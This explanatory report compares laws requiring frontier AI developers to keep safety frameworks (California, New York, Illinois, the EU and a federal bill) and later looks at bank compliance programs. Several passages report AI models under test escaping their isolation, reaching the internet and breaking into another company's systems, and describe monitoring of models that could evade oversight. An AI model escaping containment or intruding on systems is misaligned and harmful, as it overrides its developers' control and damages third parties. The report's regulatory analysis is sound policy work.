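# Mandatory safety frameworks for frontier AI developers and the agency that would supervise them

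## What is a mandatory safety framework, and what does supervision add?

A safety framework is a document in which a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) sets out how it will find and limit the catastrophic risks of those models. Catastrophic here means mass casualties or very large property damage, for example from a biological weapon that a model helped someone build. Companies began writing these documents voluntarily in 2023. A framework becomes mandatory when a law requires the company to have one. Depending on the law, the company may also have to follow its framework, make it meet some standard, and show outsiders that it has done both. Supervision adds a public agency whose officials can look inside the company and have some discretion over how to respond to what they find.

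### What a framework contains

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them.

A framework starts with a list of risk domains. The most common are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could make models improve faster than anyone can make them safe. Google also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend, while Cohere concentrates on risks such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

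For each domain, most companies then set a capability threshold, a description of what a model would have to be able to do to require new protection. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons. Such a threshold is the "if" part of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls an "if-then commitment", in which a company takes specified measures if a model reaches that level.

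Evaluations test how close a model is to a framework's capability thresholds. They range from automated question sets to trials in which volunteers attempt a task with and without the model's help. A weak test makes a model look safer than it is, so in seven of the twelve frameworks the company also commits to drawing out the model's full ability.

The measures on the "then" side fall into two groups. Deployment safeguards limit what users can get from a model. The company trains the model to refuse some requests, screens requests and answers with separate programs called classifiers, restricts access, and watches for misuse. Weight security protects the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copied them could run the model without the company's filters. By METR's count, all twelve frameworks cover deployment safeguards and eleven cover weight security. Only eight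 companies state conditions under which they would halt development.

The rest of a framework covers incident response and internal governance. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five of the frameworks with international standards for risk management. Companies often provided channels for staff to report breaches of the framework, and some had procedures for serious incidents. They also named decision-makers. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides with the chief executive whether some measures are sufficient, and OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, with a board committee above it. The companies explained less about why they set a threshold where they did, or how a test score translates into the likelihood and severity of harm, which leaves outsiders little basis for judging the thresholds.

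### From a test result to a release decision

Suppose a fictional developer, Larkfield, has a framework with a threshold that a model crosses if it can enable a person with a biology degree and no further training to produce a known dangerous pathogen. The steps below follow the process in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), but the numbers are made up.

Larkfield begins with a cheap automated test. It has set an alert line at 70% correct answers, deliberately below the point where its biologists think the real danger starts, so that it has time to act. The new model scores 78%. That result only triggers a closer look. Larkfield recruits sixty biology graduates and asks them to plan the work on paper, half of them with the model and half with a search engine. Outside experts grade the plans and pass 40% of those from the first group and 10% of those from the second. Larkfield concludes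 that the model has reached the threshold. (Had its experts found the model still far from the threshold and the risk acceptable, a process like Google's would have let them raise the alert line instead.)

Larkfield then adds a classifier for biology questions, tightens access to the weights, and pays testers to try to get past these safeguards. The testers find two ways around the classifier, and Larkfield closes both. Its staff then write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for a stated use. A committee of senior managers reads it, weighs the remaining risk, and approves a public release with the classifier on. Vetted laboratories get access without the classifier.

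Much of this rests on judgment, and Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. In deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, and what other companies already offer. If a rival's model is equally capable and poorly protected, Google may count the added risk from its own release as low. For misuse risks, Google requires deployment safeguards to have reduced the risk before external release, but not before internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company.

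In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It had also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the models being monitored. When a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected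 to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

On September 1 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating. OpenAI also judged its safeguards sufficient for release, with limits on access to the cyber capabilities, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here’s why it matters*. The framework changed what OpenAI did, at some expense. But OpenAI wrote the threshold and decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough, though it planned to involve government agencies and safety organisations in the testing.

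### Voluntary beginnings

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. Over half of the companies with frameworks announced them only in 2025, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated index, lists six signatories that had yet to publish, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

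People have argued for making safety frameworks mandatory for as long as the frameworks have existed. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, called self-regulation an important first step that was unlikely to be enough. It argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, and that a company cannot reliably prevent misuse after release or stop the technology from spreading. Commercial incentives are another reason for a mandate, because a developer bears the full cost of delaying a model but only part of the harm if the model does damage.

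Later changes to Anthropic's policy supported the critics' case. Until February 2026 the company had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection, which implied that it would pause if it fell short. Version 3.0 dropped that language and moved the most demanding measures into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic explained that a company that paused alone would hand the lead to less careful rivals. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably because Anthropic had kept its existing safeguards, the old commitment had always contained an escape clause, and they preferred candour to a promise the company would probably not keep. They may well be right, but the episode also shows that a company can drop a voluntary commitment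 when it decides that competition no longer allows it. Anthropic now writes that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all relevant developers and determined which safety arguments were adequate.

Voluntary frameworks have the advantage of being easy to revise. In a field this young, a company may need to revise its framework often, and a law has to allow that.

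### Four duties that a law can impose

"Mandatory" can mean several things, and a company's remaining freedom depends on which of them a legislature has chosen.

The lightest duty is to publish a framework. If the law required nothing more, Larkfield could post its biology threshold on its website, skip the trial with the graduates, and release the model without a filter, all without breaking the safety law. It might still break general laws against deceiving customers or investors. Publication still has some value, since journalists, researchers and rivals can compare what companies promise.

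A duty to follow the framework closes that gap. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. But the company still decides what the framework says. Larkfield could make its threshold much harder to reach by redefining it as a model that enables a person with no scientific education at all, or it could remove biology from the document. Either way, it would still comply in full. Companies do change what their frameworks cover, sometimes for defensible reasons. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion out of the framework and into other company policies.

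A legal duty to follow its own framework can also discourage a company from making ambitious promises, because breaking any of them would then be a legal breach. Williams and Freund report a version of this problem from before any legal duty applied. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have triggered very burdensome measures, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. Anthropic now calls its main policy voluntary and covers its statutory obligations in a separate compliance framework.

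A minimum standard limits what the company may write in its framework. The standard can be broad ("reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level") or require specific contents. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice, for example, must define measurable tiers of risk for each systemic risk they identify, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. This keeps a company from listing only thresholds that its model has already passed. But if the law requires nothing more, Larkfield still judges its own compliance. It can choose the test, interpret an ambiguous result in its own favour, and keep the data to itself. Any mistake may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

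The most demanding duty is to prove to an official or an independent auditor that the company has followed its framework and that the framework meets the standard. Even under this duty, Larkfield could lawfully choose the cheaper of two sufficient safeguards and accept any risk the standard allows. It could also release the model before the reviewer had finished, unless the law required approval first.

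A legislature can combine these duties in different ways. Anthropic already has a third party check each year whether it has kept its main procedural commitments. This provides some proof of compliance, but only with commitments that Anthropic wrote itself.

### The theory behind the design

Regulators faced this problem long before AI, and Cary Coglianese and David Lazer named one solution in their 2003 article "Management-Based Regulation". Under this approach, the regulator requires a company to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them, and carry out the plan. The regulator does not prescribe the equipment or methods the company must use, or set the results it must achieve. Coglianese and Lazer thought this approach most promising where companies differ too much for a single prescription and where the regulator cannot easily measure results. Frontier AI fits both conditions,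 because a measure that suits one model may be useless for the next, and no inspector can count the catastrophes that a safeguard prevented.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described a closely related idea, enforced self-regulation, in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. The company writes its own rules, and the agency approves them or sends them back. Once the agency approves the rules, violating them is illegal. The company's compliance staff do most of the checking, and the agency oversees them.

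A law that obliges developers to follow frameworks that no official has approved adopts only half of the Ayres and Braithwaite scheme. It gives private rules legal force without anyone having decided that they are good enough.

Approval requires an agency that can tell a good framework from a poor one. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, assume that regulators are better placed to judge whether company practices are adequate than to write detailed rules. They therefore recommend that governments start with high-level principles, have regulators and third parties closely watch how companies apply them, and build up expertise in the meantime. They accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if their assumptions are wrong.

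### Compliance and adequacy

A compliance audit checks whether a developer did what its own framework says. An audit of Larkfield would check whether it ran the trial with the graduates and got the committee's signature before the release. An adequacy assessment judges whether the framework, if followed, limits the risk enough. In Larkfield's case, this means judging whether the classifier, working exactly as described, would stop a determined biology graduate from getting the help.

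A company can do well on compliance and badly on adequacy, or the reverse. After its first year under its policy, Anthropic (2026) listed several occasions on which it had missed the letter of its own requirements. It finished one set of evaluations three days after the end of a three-month interval. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step before answering. Anthropic considered the risk minimal in every case, which is easy to believe of the three-day delay. It responded by clarifying the interval and lengthening it to six months so that staff would not have to rush. A compliance auditor would probably have found fewer late evaluations after that. But counting missed deadlines cannot show whether the framework is adequate, which depends partly on whether six months is short enough for models that change this quickly.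 The missing techniques were the more serious lapse, because a weak test can miss a dangerous ability even when it finishes on time.

### What supervision adds

Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines supervision as officials having both strong powers to gather information and discretionary authority to act on it. His model is bank supervision. Supervisors can read internal documents, sit in on meetings, and question employees at any level without first opening a formal investigation. They can then respond with anything from informal advice to a demand for changes or a delay to a launch.

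At Larkfield, a supervisor could ask for the raw trial results and talk to the scientist who set the alert line at 70%. The supervisor might learn that a colleague had argued for 60%. They might then only suggest another round of tests, or they might delay the release if the answers were poor. According to the essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, supervisors generally look first at how well a company manages risk, and examine the underlying risk only when they have cause. For instance, they might try to reproduce a surprising test result. Their routine work is therefore closer to an adequacy assessment than to a check for missed deadlines.

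Under fixed rules, the law sets the test and perhaps the passing score in advance. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce. But these rules also go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking.

Licensing makes official permission a condition of training or releasing a model. Wills's proposal borrows from this approach. The legislature would prohibit certain activities, such as training with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision, and in extreme cases supervisors could revoke a licence. Supervision adds continued monitoring after the company receives permission, whereas a licence alone involves only a single decision.

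Under after-the-fact enforcement, authorities act only after harm or a visible breach. Wills doubts that liability deals well with risks to society at large, such as the use of a model to develop weapons. Outsiders also may not know what to look for. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal cybersecurity test got around the controls that isolated them, reached the internet, and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The incident did not involve a public release. Supervisors with access to internal work could have examined the test environment beforehand, though they might still have missed the weakness.

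Wills acknowledges that these powers carry risks. Officials can use their discretion arbitrarily, and companies may not know how to comply. Officials may also grow too deferential to an industry that pays far better than government, or may press too hard and hold back useful innovation. The confidential information they collect would attract hackers. In the full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills would therefore allow supervision only where it could achieve the aim, no other form of regulation could, and the aim matters enough to justify the risks of official discretion. Wills believes that frontier AI meets this test, largely because the technology changes faster than legislators can write rules for it. That argument is strongest while nobody knows which rules would work. Schuett and colleagues expect regulation to become more rule-based over time, and Wills's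 test would leave less room for discretion wherever a good rule becomes available.

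## Which laws already require safety frameworks, and who oversees them?

Three US states and the European Union have laws that require frontier developers to assess and limit catastrophic risks. California's took effect in January 2026. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the framework duty in Illinois begins a year later. The state laws require frameworks to cover much the same topics, and none sets a level of safety that a framework must reach. They differ mainly in which officials receive the developers' reports and what those officials may do next. Only EU officials have a clear power to decide that a developer's safeguards are inadequate. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would displace much of the state legislation and create a federal office to set minimum requirements.

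### Whom the state laws cover

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025. It was the first US statute specifically for frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois borrowed its main definitions. In all three states, a frontier model is one whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the same developer. Anyone who trains such a model must publish a short transparency report when releasing it and must report serious incidents.

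Only "large" frontier developers need a framework. New York adopted California's threshold of more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Illinois uses the same figure. A company headquartered outside a state can still be covered by its law. New York's, for instance, applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state.

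A developer's revenue is a rough guide to how dangerous its models are. Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer with the biology threshold, had raised $4 billion from investors, spent most of it on training, and earned $80 million from customers. It would need no framework in any of the three states, however capable its model was. To close this gap, New York legislators have proposed a bill, known as RAISE Act 2.0, that would also cover developers that spend more than $1 billion on models within three years, PYMNTS reported in *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*.

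The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the laws further. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. Read literally, the definition excludes a model that helps a human hacker plan and run a billion-dollar attack, because a person is directing the attack. The omission is odd, given that cybersecurity is the field in which OpenAI rated a model "Critical" in 2026.

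### What a framework must contain

The New York text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists ten topics. A large developer has to describe how it:

- draws on national and international standards and industry practice;
- sets and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- applies safeguards according to the results;
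- reviews those results and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updates the framework;
- secures the weights of unreleased models;
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- governs itself so that staff carry all this out;
- manages risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.

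Illinois requires frameworks to cover the same ten topics. Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, calls the frameworks that California and New York require identical. The New York and Illinois laws differ slightly in wording, which could matter in court. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while Illinois requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them.

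The statutes require the developer to describe each of these topics, but the developer still chooses the threshold, the test and the amount of risk it will accept. Larkfield could not easily drop biology from its framework, since the statutes name biological weapons in their definition of catastrophic risk. But it could presumably satisfy the item on third parties by describing very limited use of them.

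Once Larkfield has published its framework, it must comply with it. It must also review the framework every year and, within 30 days after a material change, publish the new version with a justification. The public can therefore see if Larkfield weakens its framework, though perhaps only after the change has taken effect, but these rules don't prevent Larkfield from weakening it.

With each new or substantially modified model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its catastrophic risks or its compliance, though the laws excuse statements that were made in good faith and reasonable at the time. It may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if it describes and justifies the redactions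 and keeps the unredacted text for five years.

The incident rules set a high threshold for reporting. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a thief copied Larkfield's most dangerous model, Larkfield might not have to report the theft until someone was hurt. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to subvert monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

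### California and Illinois

In California, developers report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to fires and earthquakes. They also send it catastrophic risk assessments, as Mayer Brown explains in *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). Developers publish their frameworks on their own websites, and no official approves them. The office can adopt regulations that accept a federal incident-reporting scheme in place of the state's, but it has no general power to write rules on frameworks or to inspect developers. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks the law.

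SB 53's limits were deliberate. Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a working group whose recommendations SB 53 was meant to carry out. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require an independent audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must register from January 2027 and must have a safety framework and an annual audit from January 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee cannot depend on the result.

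The auditor decides whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's framework and transparency requirements, including the requirement to follow the developer's own framework. The auditor also describes material deviations, recommends improvements, and examines internal controls, such as whether the executives responsible for the framework have real authority. The act calls only for this compliance audit, not an adequacy assessment, so Larkfield could pass even if it had set its biology threshold too high.

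The state also sees less than the auditor does. Larkfield must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, though it can require the auditor to read them on Larkfield's premises and take no copies. Larkfield then sends a redacted report to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the act allows the redactions even if those officials ask for access to the report. The emergency agency can decide what a registration form must contain and which federal standards it will accept in place of the state's, but it cannot order Larkfield to change its framework. Only the attorney general can sue over a breach.

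### What New York's office may do

New York comes closest to having a dedicated supervisor. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The state has named it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). DIGIT's first full-time employee started only in September 2026, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026).

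From the start of 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement for the office's register and pay its share of the office's costs before it can build, release or run a frontier model in New York. The statement names the company's significant owners and a contact person who must receive the office's inquiries. It doesn't have to cover the safety of the company's models unless the office asks for that. The office may be able to do so, because the act requires "all the information" that the office prescribes for the form. The office can penalise a company for not filing, but it cannot refuse registration because a framework is poor.

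The office also receives confidential information. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts. The department's guidance sets the deadline for these summaries at 30 days after the end of each quarter, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The public can also report suspected incidents. The office must review the developers' incident reports, can pass them to other authorities, and must consider sending them to the attorney general. From 2028, it will publish an annual report in which it can recommend changes to the law.

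Its most important power is to make rules. Section 1429 authorises the office to adopt regulations "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". It also lets the office consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as information after an incident, plans and protocols for sharing information, and the transmission of frameworks to the office. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) calls the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority broad.

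It is unclear how broad the office's rulemaking power is. A rule requiring developers to submit their published frameworks would add little, but the section's wording seems to allow a rule covering the unredacted versions, which would add a good deal. The office could probably also define what it means to describe a topic "in detail". A rule that every developer must use a particular biology threshold would be much harder to defend, because the act refers to the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" and doesn't set their level.

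The RAISE Act gives the office no express power to enter a developer's premises, question its staff, demand its internal test results, or approve or reject a framework. The department can examine banks under other statutes, but the RAISE Act does not extend that authority to AI companies. If a developer breaks its own framework, the attorney general, who announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026, brings the case.

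When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she promised an office that "will assess large frontier developers", according to her announcement, reposted as *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. In the statute, however, the department assesses developers only in the sense of billing them. A new research centre at Binghamton University will nonetheless work with DIGIT to review the frameworks that companies submit, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. If the centre tells the office that Larkfield's threshold is too high, the office can raise this with Larkfield but has no clear way to make the company change it.

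DIGIT only partly meets Wills's definition of supervision. It has some power to gather information and could expand that power by rule, but it can do little about what it learns beyond referral, publicity and persuasion. RAISE Act 2.0, which is still a proposal, would bring it closer to supervision. It would require annual outside audits and a senior officer's certification of filings, and give regulators more authority to scrutinise model development, as Fox-Sowell (2026) reported in *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*. It could also let the state limit the computing power that companies use.

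### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls into this category. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, and there is no revenue test.

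The requirement to have a safety framework comes from the Code of Practice, not the act itself. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission endorsed it in 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to write a framework with the measurable risk tiers described earlier, and to give unredacted access to it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. They also send the office a report on each model, normally by the time it goes on the market. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. A company that does not sign must show that it meets the act's duties in some other adequate way.

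Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and information from a provider. If these are insufficient, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary, and appoint outside experts to help. It can then require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model, and it can impose fines.

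Because the underlying duty is to mitigate risk, following the framework is not a complete defence. Suppose Larkfield's classifier works exactly as its framework describes, but a determined biology graduate can still get the help. Larkfield would pass that part of its Illinois audit, but in the EU the Commission could find that it had not mitigated the risk.

By mid-October 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face.

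These cases would test how far the law reaches into a company. Some lawyers argue that they fall outside it because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. If the exemption prevails, the EU's stronger powers could start too late to address risks that arise while a developer is still building and testing a model.

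| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration 2027, framework and audit 2028 | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
| **Who needs a framework** | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Signatories to the Code whose models pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
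| **What it must contain** | A description of the developer's approach to listed topics | Ten topics, "in detail" | The same ten topics | Measurable risk tiers and the safeguards for them |
| **Who receives reports** | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, in the financial regulator | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
| **Can that body write rules?** | Only to accept federal incident-reporting standards | Yes, to implement the act and perhaps to add reporting duties | No general power | The Commission can set common rules if a code proves inadequate |
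| **Can it demand internal documents?** | No express power | No express power, but a rule could require more reporting | Only the redacted audit report | Yes |
| **Can it judge adequacy?** | No | No express power | No | Yes |

### The FRONTIER Act

No federal statute requires a safety framework, and the accord the White House announced in September 2026 is voluntary. The main attempt to make frameworks mandatory is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July 2026. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a revision on November 19. Congress had enacted neither version by early December. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and a member of the next Congress would then have to reintroduce it.

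The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in every tier have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The two upper tiers also depend on both revenue and spending on AI development over the preceding 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
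| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a framework, an annual compliance audit and registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also regular adequacy assessments by a licensed verifier |

If Larkfield had $80 million in revenue and billions in spending, it would need a framework under the federal proposal but not under the state laws. A laboratory that spent just as much but sold almost nothing would still not need one. The federal office could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them, so it could not extend the requirement to smaller companies if cheaper training methods let them develop dangerous capabilities.

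The bill also widens the definition of catastrophic risk to include help with a "cyber weapon", so a human-directed cyberattack could count. It makes theft of model weights and loss of control of a model reportable whether or not anyone is hurt.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would oversee all this. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to issue regulations setting minimum requirements for frameworks, and would then review them every year. None of the three state laws provides for such regulations. A minimum requirement could, for example, oblige Larkfield to test for help with pathogens in a specified way. The framework section of the July text lists topics much like those in the state laws but does not mention the regulations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says frameworks must conform to them, which was evidently the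 intention.

Each large developer would hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had substantially complied with its framework. For the very large ones, a private verifier licensed by the Under Secretary would also judge, at least every six months, whether the framework and safeguards were adequate. Under the bill, mitigation is adequate if it makes a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is unusual because a more useful model could pass with a level of danger that would make a less useful one fail. Verifiers would also have to compare benefits such as faster drug discovery with risks such as a small chance of a pandemic, and no established method exists for doing so.

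The Under Secretary would receive the audit and assessment reports, could see the material behind the assessments, and could order an extra assessment after an incident. A developer that published a redacted framework would also have to send the Under Secretary the full version. But the bill gives the Under Secretary's own staff no general right to examine a company, so the office would supervise mostly through private auditors and verifiers. The Secretary of Commerce would have a separate emergency power.

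In exchange, the bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits or incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, regulate companies that use AI, protect minors, and set terms for their own purchases. State attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue over breaches. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause targets, although the word "new" might seem to protect laws already in force.

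The preemption clause in the July text has no delayed start, but a large developer would have a year after enactment to publish its first federal framework. If Congress passed the text in March 2027, states might have to stop enforcing their framework laws at once, with no federal duty in place until March 2028. Most large developers would probably keep their existing frameworks, but no law would clearly require them to follow those frameworks during that year.

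### Whether to stop at disclosure

Some people want the law to require only that developers publish their plans and test results. The American Enterprise Institute, a research organisation in Washington, supported this approach in its October 2026 report *Regulating the Frontier*. California and New York both moved partway towards it. Hochul objected that the first version of the RAISE Act would impose "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough. The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law.

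A good argument for this restraint is that nobody yet knows which safeguards are sufficient, so an official who required particular ones might lock the whole industry into a mistake. Disclosure is a small burden by comparison, and it produces the evidence needed to write better rules. The New York legislature found that developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information. Standardised disclosure addresses that problem directly. Customers and investors can press the developers that lag behind, and a company that lies about its safety can face a penalty.

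This works only to the extent that outsiders can tell good practice from bad using what companies publish, and often they cannot. Larkfield could report truthfully that its model fell below its biology threshold, but leave out that the test was weak because it gave the model no time to reason. If the staff believed the test was sound, even the ban on misleading statements might not apply. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies explain little about why they set thresholds where they do, and the state laws let developers black out some of the rest.

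Supporters of going further often say "trust but verify", meaning that developers know their models best but someone independent should check what they report. A compliance audit like the one in Illinois fits this approach well, and the worry about premature standards hardly applies to it. The auditor can check whether Larkfield ran the test it promised without knowing the right biology threshold. Such audits cost money and may lead companies to promise less, but they do not require the state to decide what is safe.

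Judging whether a framework is adequate is harder. To reject one, an official or a verifier needs a view on how much risk is too much and whether a given safeguard would work. Advocates of disclosure are right that knowledge about this is limited, but leaving the matter to the developer still requires someone to make the judgment. Larkfield's managers make it every time they approve a release, with the same limited knowledge and a commercial interest in the answer. That is a reason to let an outsider question their judgment even before anyone can write a good general rule for it, and an office that only receives what companies choose to publish is poorly placed to do so.

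## How do mandatory compliance programs work in other industries?

US law has long required companies in other industries to write and carry out their own plans for preventing harm. Banks must run anti-money-laundering programs, publicly traded companies must check their accounting controls, and meat plants must plan how to keep dangerous bacteria out of food. These mandatory compliance programs consist of the internal policies, controls, staff and testing that a law requires a company to maintain.

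The company does most of the compliance work, as it would under an AI safety framework. How well an outsider can judge that work depends largely on whether the industry has an agreed method for telling good programs from poor ones. Food processing has a fairly precise method, and accounting has a workable one. Banking, which Wills takes as the model for AI supervision, has much less of one.

### What a bank must do about money laundering

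The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to help find criminal money. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, administers the act. In 1992 Congress let the Treasury set minimum standards for compliance programs, and in 2001 it made the programs compulsory, according to FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026).

eCFR's *Subpart B—Programs*, the current rule, requires a bank to have internal controls, someone responsible for day-to-day compliance, staff training, independent testing, and procedures for learning about customers and monitoring their accounts. Beyond that, the bank designs the program to suit its own risks, so a bank that lends to farmers in one county needs a less extensive program than one that wires money to forty countries.

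Suppose a flower importer wants to open a bank account. The bank must first collect the company's name, address and taxpayer number. It then has to verify the company's identity, perhaps from its articles of incorporation, and check the name against government lists of suspected terrorists. The bank also needs a procedure for customers it cannot verify, including rules for when to refuse or close an account.

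Corran must also identify anyone who owns 25% or more of Tansy and one person who runs it. The bank has to verify their identities, but National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule* explains that it may take the company's word that they are the real owners unless it has reason to doubt it. A launderer can therefore put a cousin's name on the form. Since February 2026 banks have not had to repeat this check every time an existing customer opens another account, and in November FinCEN proposed writing that relief into the rule.

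The bank then watches for activity that does not fit the customer. Corran expects Tansy to receive card payments from florists and to pay growers in Colombia. In June, someone makes nine cash deposits of $9,000 into Tansy's account at several branches, and Tansy wires the total to an electronics dealer in a third country. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so repeated deposits just under that amount are a classic warning sign. Corran's software flags the pattern, and an analyst finds no ordinary explanation.

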